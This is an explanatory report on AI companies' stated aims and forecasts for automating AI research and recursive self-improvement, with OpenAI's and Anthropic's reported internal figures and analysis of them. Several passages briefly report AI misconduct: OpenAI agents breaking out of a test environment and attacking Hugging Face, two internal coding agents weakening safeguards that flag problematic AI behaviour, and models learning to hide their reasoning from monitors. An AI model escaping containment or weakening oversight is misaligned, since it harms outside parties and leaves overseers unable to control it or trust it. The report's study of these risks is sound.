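# AI company leaders' stated goal of automating AI research

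## What it means to automate AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI: choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging results. Since 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that they are working towards it, and some have given dates. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an "automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision", with a target of March 2028. Fortune (2026) counted OpenAI among many AI companies pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that RSI was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently. Companies are now starting to pursue it, while many of the people involved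 ask whether they should.

People use the terms "automated AI R&D" and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) loosely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. By that definition, automation began years ago, when researchers first had one generation of models help write the code for the next. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and notes that RSI often means the end point, where the process needs no human intervention. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies count any feedback from AI into the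 improvement of models as RSI, while others count only AI that does the job with full autonomy. Under the broader definition, a company can truthfully announce "early RSI" if it has only a good coding assistant.

### The work, phase by phase

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to list the tasks that AI researchers do. It modeled the list on O\*NET, the American database that economists use to break occupations into tasks. O\*NET itself is far too coarse for this purpose, since its nearest match to an AI company's researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI later used the same phases to sort the work that its researchers hand to AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own, using tools). The table shows the six phases of an invented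 project in which a team tests whether removing low-quality text from the training data produces a better model.

| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Spending a month on data quality and postponing a new training method |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning two small models that differ only in their training text |
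| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the filter and producing the cleaned text |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Starting both training runs and restarting one after a crash |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Checking whether the better score is more than noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing up the result for the team that trains the main model |

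Some AI research work is much easier to automate than the rest. Toner and colleagues separate the typical tasks of a research engineer (implementing experiments, watching them for crashes, fixing bugs, collecting data) from those of a research scientist (forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results, dividing up computing power). They rank the work by how difficult it is for AI, from software and hardware engineering, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, to strategy and leadership.

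The upper rungs require what researchers call taste, the judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. Taste is hard to train because the feedback is poor. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but a research direction may take months to produce results, and nobody sees what the rejected direction would have yielded. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also found that, across the field, systems that train on their own output improve where something can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where nothing can. They say setting a research direction poses a further problem because someone has to choose what is worth checking.

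Epoch AI's list describes how humans do research, and AI systems may not need to do everything on it. For example, they might share information without writing the memos that human researchers use to summarize their findings. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, which the list would miss.

### Four degrees of automation

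Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. These ratings cover single tasks, so four degrees of automation are more useful for describing who is running the research: tools that help researchers, a system that does assigned tasks, a system that runs whole projects, and full RSI.

When AI is used as a tool, the researcher on the data-quality project writes the filter, and a model completes lines of code or suggests bug fixes. The researcher directs every step and reviews every change.

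A system that does assigned tasks takes over more of the labor. The researcher specifies the experiment, and the system writes the filter, launches both training runs and returns a comparison. A person still chooses the question and decides what would count as an answer. OpenAI's "automated research intern", its target for September 2026, fits this description because the company defined it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even a month-long task would belong to this degree of automation if a person framed it and will judge the result.

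A system that runs whole projects starts from a much vaguer request, such as one for a better model at the same cost. It picks the experiments, drops the unproductive ones and returns weeks later with a result and supporting evidence. People choose among projects and decide whether to use the results. This degree of automation matches Fortune's description of OpenAI's planned automated researcher, a system that could set its own research questions and experiment with less supervision.

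The step from assigned tasks to whole projects may be larger than it looks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. If he is right, a system could do every task on Epoch AI's list and still be unable to run a project. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers have made a similar point about coding agents, that those that respond to engineers' requests are a long way from those that manage the entire endeavor.

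Under full RSI, no person needs to be in the loop. The system itself decides to work on data quality, trains a successor on the cleaned text, finds that the successor is better and hands the work over to it. The successor then does the same. This repetition matters as much as the absence of people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the defining feature of RSI is that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate this. The loop can run through many agents, automated tests and a great deal of computing equipment, and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

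Chen and colleagues draw a different line, based on who validates an improvement. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a "human on the loop", a person audits the outcomes of an automatic process and controls what the company deploys. In a "closed loop", no person takes part. They also separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, in which the system changes the standard too. A model that corrects its own drafts, or trains on those of its proofs that a checker has accepted, is doing bounded self-refinement. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern this bounded kind.

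The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports another scale, with five levels, by a group of 35 researchers. Anthropic has described a continuum that runs from humans writing all the code to agents that design and train their successors. Where to divide the levels is partly a matter of convenience, and one company can be at different levels in different phases of research, such as when agents run its experiments but people make all the decisions.

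### Good's argument and the idea of takeoff

The reasoning behind RSI goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist. According to Good's note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the amended version in May 1964. Later writers therefore date the argument to either 1964 or 1965.

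In a passage from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

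The claim about design follows from the definition, but the explosion does not, because the argument includes no premise about the rate of progress. Suppose each generation of AI is an equal step up in ability, and the first one built by AI takes 12 months. If every later generation takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and the total never passes 24 months, however many generations follow. If the easy improvements come first and each generation takes a quarter longer than the last, the intervals are 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, and progress slows down even though AI is still building each generation.

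Good also began with a machine already more capable than any person. Current discussion starts earlier, with systems that do part of the work alongside people, and Epoch AI notes that on some definitions an intelligence explosion could begin well before AI research is fully automated. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with sharpening the concept in the 2000s under the name "seed AI". His criterion was that self-improvement should increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task.

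Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it "fast" or "slow" depending on how long it takes, but they do not always mean the same number of months or years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this period as a transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which recursive self-improvement (RSI) could make "explosive", particularly if systems improve themselves with full autonomy across many capabilities. Because takeoff refers to a period rather than to the process of RSI, someone can expect AI to do all AI research by a given year and still expect a slow takeoff.

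### Amdahl's law

Automation may speed up part of AI research long before the whole process is automated. Speeding up only part of a process brings diminishing returns, because the remaining parts come to dominate the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

A project might take 100 days, with 80 spent on work that AI can speed up, such as writing code and analyzing data, and 20 on work that it cannot. If AI makes the 80 days of work ten times faster, that work takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so the project is only about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes the same work a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project can become at most 5 times faster.

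In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Once *s* is large, raising *p* speeds up the whole project far more than raising *s* further. When *p* is 95%, a tenfold speedup of that share makes the project nearly 7 times faster, and the maximum possible speedup rises to 20 times. The remaining hard tasks also take up a larger share of the project's time. In the 28-day version, the 20 unchanged days make up 71% of the time, up from 20% before. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a larger share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run itself still takes days on the chips.

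The calculation assumes that the share *p* stays fixed, but it may change. Toner and colleagues describe one view in which faster progress soon automates the remaining tasks too, so the ceiling keeps rising, and another in which research keeps creating new work that only people can do. Neither outcome follows from the law, but it does imply that a speed-up in coding, however large, does not produce an equal speed-up in research.

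### Forecasts, aims, reports and warnings

Company leaders make four kinds of statements about automating AI research, and different evidence would show each kind to be wrong.

An aim is something a company is trying to do, as OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher. Missing a target date would mean that the plan had failed, but the company could still have been sincere about the aim. Moving staff and computing power to other work would suggest that the company was not pursuing the aim. A target date tells outsiders when to check for success, provided the company has said beforehand what will count as success.

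A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whether or not anyone is trying to make it happen. OpenAI's expectation about bottlenecks is a forecast, and it would be wrong if automation spread but researchers kept dividing their time as before. Forecasts with dates are easier to test because anyone can check on that date whether the predicted thing exists. Forecasts with probabilities are harder to test, because someone who gives an event a 60% chance isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. Judging that person's accuracy requires a long record of such forecasts.

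Reports of results describe the past or present, so outsiders could in principle check them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reached its research-intern goal, "according to its own metrics", as Fortune put it. Such a report is refuted if someone repeats the measurement and gets a different result. It can also mislead even if its numbers are right, because the tasks measured may be easier than a label like "research intern" suggests.

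Warnings are usually conditional claims that harm may follow if developers take some step without a particular safeguard. In November 2025 OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement (RSI). If no catastrophe occurred, that would not refute the warning, because people might have heeded it. Better evidence against it would be highly capable systems running for a long time without the safeguards and doing no harm, though few people would want to run that test. OpenAI later admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely with aligned systems, meaning systems that act as people intend and hold to human values in new situations. That claim is easier to overturn, because a method that worked would be enough.

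*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, a TIME article (Perrigo, 2026), described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning about self-improving AI while pursuing it. When OpenAI wrote of "strong progress" towards its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, it reported progress and restated an aim in the same sentence. It gave no probability of meeting that target, though a reader could easily mistake the sentence for a forecast that the system will exist by then.

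## OpenAI's essay, its two deadlines and its reported results

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the general case for using AI in AI research in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*. OpenAI announced its research-intern and automated-researcher targets that October.

Altman began by arguing that the hard-won insights behind GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, would take the field very far. People could now use such models to do AI research faster, which he thought was perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI. Faster research might lead to better algorithms or new computing hardware, and so to better tools. He also described two feedback loops outside the laboratory. The money that AI makes pays for more data centers, and robots may eventually build other robots, as well as the chip factories and data centers that AI needs.

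Altman wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year (a tenfold speed-up) or in a month (a 120-fold one). He offered these as hypotheticals and didn't say how likely either was. The closest thing to a measurement in the essay is his secondhand remark that scientists say they are two or three times more productive than before AI.

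He was more careful about RSI. He wrote that using today's tools to find insights is not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with full autonomy, but he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He was describing AI as a tool, the lowest of the four degrees of automation. The word "larval" also implies that this use of AI will develop into full recursive self-improvement, which the plain description does not.

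The essay opens with the claim that "the takeoff has started", and Altman later calls technological progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. These two ideas are in tension. Anything that doubles at a steady rate looks that way from every point on its curve, so the shape gives no reason to pick 2025 as the start of a takeoff. But if AI made research ten times faster, the doubling time would shrink and the curve would become steeper than an exponential. The two ideas are compatible if "takeoff" just means a period of any length, and Altman may mean something like this when he writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit". On that reading, the opening line describes the current stage of AI and gives very little indication of how fast it will progress.

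In one of the essay's dated forecasts, Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and it did. That October, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Two deadlines instead of a definition of AGI

In the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (October 28, 2025), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the two dates. Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for capable AI research interns by September 2026. It wanted a "fully automated AI researcher", a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, by March 2028.

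He measured progress by how long a task would take a person. He put the current models at about five hours, citing their results in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He expected this figure to keep growing quickly, partly because models could spend far more computing power on a single problem, up to whole data centers for a scientific breakthrough. The measure counts human working time, so a model that solves a five-hour problem in ten minutes still scores five hours. It also depends heavily on the kind of problem. Contest problems are fully specified and have answers that can be clearly scored, so five hours of contest work is much easier to automate than five hours of open-ended research. The 2028 target also requires the system to carry a project through mostly on its own.

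When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki answered that people would look back on these years as the transition. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought setting a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and defining what that means, was more useful than looking for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. But neither said on the livestream how large a project the automated researcher must complete or how good the results must be. When OpenAI published two pieces on RSI the following September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said, "I think it's their new AGI".

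Both men hedged the dates. Pachocki said that they might be quite wrong, and Altman said that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". In a recap on X, Altman wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", and added that OpenAI was being open about it because of the potential impact, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", but Pachocki had presented them as internal goals that OpenAI plans around, and Altman had called them "plausible", so they are better read as aims. Altman came closer to a forecast later in the same livestream, when he said that OpenAI thought Pachocki's research would succeed and that the company might then need much more than the $1.4 trillion of infrastructure it had already committed to, though a company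 raising money on that scale has a reason to sound confident.

### The intern goal, met by OpenAI's own measurements

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quoted the company's definition, which covers well-defined tasks done under human direction, some of them a few days long. It also quoted Altman's much vaguer phrase from 2025, "an intern-level AI research assistant". Pachocki had been a little more specific on the livestream, saying that the interns would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power.

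Pachocki describes an effect on OpenAI's staff, while the 2026 definition is about a type of task, so a system could satisfy one and fail the other. Agents that finished three-day tasks would meet the definition, but if their output took staff three days to check, they wouldn't speed up anyone's work. A very good debugging tool might speed up everyone's work without ever finishing a three-day task. I don't think it is right to say that OpenAI lowered its standard, since it had not said in 2025 what the standard was.

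The definition appeared in the same post as the result, though. The announcement would have been much stronger evidence if a threshold had been published a year earlier.

OpenAI's published results cover only part of the definition. A few days is roughly 24 working hours, while the longest tasks for which OpenAI gives a figure would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of that length involved at least one human intervention. That is consistent with working under human direction, but it is little evidence about tasks that last for days. On Pachocki's older description, OpenAI reported that many of its staff had the impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. It also expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its usage figures.

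An AI system sorted researchers' sessions with agents by how long the task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Such outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, and if so, the success rates describe the part of research that is easiest to check.

Most of the September figures measure how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and academics, found that the median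 researcher's monthly output of tokens, the word fragments that models produce, grew more than fiftyfold between November 2025 and June 2026.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures how long AI agents run for every human research day, not discoveries or productivity, as *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out. A researcher who leaves four agents running for 16 hours overnight adds eight agent-workdays to the total, even if all four try to fix the same bug and fail. In Fortune, however, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. OpenAI repeated the number in *The work now within reach*, a piece about what customers can do with agents, so it also serves as marketing.

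Some of the other evidence relates more directly to research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. Researchers asked each other for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate but complains that nobody outside the company can check them. It proposes watching whether better models arrive faster than before. Outsiders can observe that, but more chips or staff could produce the same acceleration, so it would not settle how much the agents contributed.

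### The November update

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18, 2026. The table combines the September figures with the November ones, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI reported.

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without human help, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
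| Success without human help, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day |

Agents' unaided success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents are only one possible explanation. The spending figures are also hard to interpret, because they rise when researchers switch to more expensive models.

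The change in tasks could matter a great deal because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate would be about 36%. If the team learned from experience and raised monitoring to three fifths, the rate would rise to about 57% without any improvement in the agents.

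The low score for serving code is a little surprising, since Toner and colleagues rank software engineering among the easier work for AI. Some engineering is evidently still hard to delegate, and by Amdahl's law, that work limits how much automating the rest can speed up research as a whole. OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

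OpenAI also surveyed 101 people to find out how much its researchers valued the agents. Given a hypothetical choice, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. That goes beyond well-defined tasks and is probably the most interesting finding in the update, but it rests on what a sample of employees remembered.

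These figures are good evidence that OpenAI has something like an intern in the everyday sense. Its researchers hand over real work that would take hours, agents finish between a third and a half of it unaided, and people correct or redo much of the rest. The evidence is weaker for tasks of "a few days", because the reported success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours. The figures also don't show how much this speeds up improvements to OpenAI's models. Tests of publicly available models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offer some outside support for the general direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's tests cannot confirm what happens inside OpenAI, where the tasks and records are private.

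### Pachocki's case for RSI and for slowing down

On the day OpenAI declared the intern goal met, it published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI, but he did not describe those results. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, shortened this to an expectation of RSI in a few years. Pachocki's own wording is more conditional. He expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development" if development stays on its current path.

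He is steering OpenAI towards RSI partly because he believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He gives much the same reason for OpenAI's earlier pursuit of computing power, which he describes as the only route to the frontier and to influence over what AGI does to the world. He stresses that this reasoning does not make a great acceleration of AI research the right choice for everyone.

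Another reason is alignment. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also observes that past progress on alignment came with progress in capability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, became possible only once models reasoned this way. He therefore wants to apply increasingly automated research to alignment. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but considers this less urgent.

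Pachocki calls defense the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He expects other people's AI to break into computer systems, pursue its own goals and perhaps help engineer pathogens. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures.

Pachocki wants slowdowns because AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages, and supervision can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until companies share safety standards,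 which he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

OpenAI had recently slowed some of its own work. After its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the share of chips that went to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59.2%, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop. Because most of the chip use shifted to other models, a slowdown of the kind Pachocki hopes for would probably have to cover a company's whole program.

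Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI shifted people towards safety. EconoTimes reports that the number of workweeks contributed to OpenAI's safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area that OpenAI tracked.

Kahn objected that Pachocki's argument is circular, because his answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. He also found it somewhat contradictory for Pachocki to make that argument while endorsing slowdowns.

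Pachocki's argument from defense assumes that other developers will build dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does. If that is true, wanting a defense makes sense, and "circular" is not quite the right criticism because he does not assume his conclusion. But every leading company can reason in the same way, and each company's defensive model then gives the others a reason to hurry. This also explains how he can favor both speed and slowdowns, since a company may feel that it cannot stop alone and still prefer that everyone slow down together. He writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but the essay doesn't specify what would trigger that or how much OpenAI would give up if the others refused to slow down.

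Kahn's objection is stronger when applied to automated alignment research. OpenAI wants powerful AI to help solve alignment, but it can rely on that help only if the AI is already aligned enough to trust. Pachocki proposes proceeding in steps, with each generation helping to build the safety case for the next. This could work if people can check every step, but he has just explained why checking is getting harder. OpenAI reported one such failure in October 2026, when two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

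## Anthropic's forecasts and Google DeepMind's more cautious statements

Anthropic's leaders talk more about when they expect AI to build AI than about when they intend to build such a system. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. He thought this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from a point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028.

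Amodei's forecast of AI that builds its successor assumes that AI's abilities keep growing exponentially, which he calls uncertain, though he points to a ten-year record. He makes a separate forecast for "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He sees a decent chance of that within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. He gives no odds for AI that builds its successor and uses only the word "may". Part of his evidence is that he can "feel the pace of progress" from inside the company, which outsiders can't check.

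The week before, Amodei had explained the mechanism on a panel in Davos with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expected companies to build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work. He added that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time. He could easily see the whole process taking a few years, and found it very hard to see it taking longer.

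The deadline for the guess about software engineers is January 2027, and "all" looks too strong because OpenAI's agents still usually failed to write model-serving code without help that autumn.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had earlier described the same step as a choice. In a Guardian interview of December 2025, excerpted in Magzter's *Ultimate Risk AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, he said humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. That could set off a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control. The 2030 date is a deadline for society, not for Anthropic. If Amodei's forecast is right, the decision will come well before then, and the companies will face it before any government does.

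### Clark's 60% forecast

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that there was a 60% or more chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He meant that a frontier model could autonomously train its own successor. He didn't expect this in 2026, though he thought somebody might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two. He said he would give 30% if pressed for a 2027 figure.

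These numbers imply that if 2027 ends without such a model, the chance of one in 2028 is about 43%, or 30 of the remaining 70 points. Clark wrote that if there is still no such model by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods, and people will have to invent something new. So he probably assigns most of the remaining 40% to the possibility that current methods never produce one.

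Clark reasons that AI research only occasionally produces a transformative idea, such as the transformer (the network design behind current language models). The rest of the time, researchers scale up a working system, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. They also run many variations on existing experiments. Clark thinks AI can already automate vast amounts of the engineering, perhaps all of it, so even uncreative systems could advance AI, though more slowly than inventive ones.

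He supports this with public benchmarks, though he admits that each is flawed. On SWE-Bench, where models fix real software bugs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. The weakest result is on PostTrainBench, the test that most resembles building a successor, where an agent has to train a small open-weight model to do better on a benchmark. The best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had trained.

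I think this is a good argument that AI could keep the existing routine going, but a weaker argument that the routine is enough. Rare ideas can still contribute a lot. If the transformer made every later round of scaling more productive, a system that can do everything except invent the next transformer lacks an important ability. Clark himself says he doesn't expect full automation in 2027 because it needs creativity. That doubt has weakened somewhat since May, because OpenAI's internal model has produced original mathematics, but proofs are unusually easy to check.

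Clark also worries about errors that build up over generations. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate each time, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes nobody corrects the errors, which is a real possibility if no human is involved.

### Anthropic's data on its own work

In June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published company data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that full RSI had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Their main figures are about Claude, Anthropic's family of models, especially Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model that spring.

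| Reported figure | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | The method of attributing lines has gaps, so the share may be higher, but it doesn't show who decided what to build |
| The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
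| In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI | Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another Claude judged success, and the mix of tasks changes |
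| Mythos Preview made the code that trains a small model run 52 times faster | The size depends on how much room the starting code leaves, and doesn't carry over to real training runs |

The staff's estimate of their output growth is only half as large as the growth in code, and Anthropic thinks even that estimate is too high. The two figures cover different groups and months, so the comparison is rough. Neither figure measures how fast the models improve. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

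The 52-fold speed-up is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute figure. On the same task, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the test sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose what to work on.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their task was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring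 rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### The next-step test

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher made a choice that sent the work off course for a while. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

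Anthropic picked these 129 moments because the human choice left room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that when it ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

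The 127 moments were a check on the judge. A judge that simply preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them here too, and it mostly didn't. They also show how far the 64% is from a claim that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a share *q* of all research decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second. The model then wins

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

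of the time, which is above one half only if *q* is more than about 68%. So researchers would have to be going astray at two out of three decisions before handing all the decisions to the model made sense. (Many real decisions fall somewhere between the two sets, so this is only a rough guide.) A team could do better by using the model's suggestion only when the researcher is about to make a mistake, but Anthropic found those moments with hindsight.

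The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence than either number alone because the models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic calls the rise an early signal, which seems about right for a single test judged by a Claude model.

### Three futures and a conditional offer

Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most and that people still do it. In response, it repeats Clark's point about routine engineering and offers two readings of the data. On the cautious reading, Claude never acquires good research taste, but people spend their time on the single-digit percentage of work that sets the direction while Claude does the rest. Research would still speed up greatly, although the work left to people would limit the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. On the bolder reading, taste is another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they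 did with explaining jokes.

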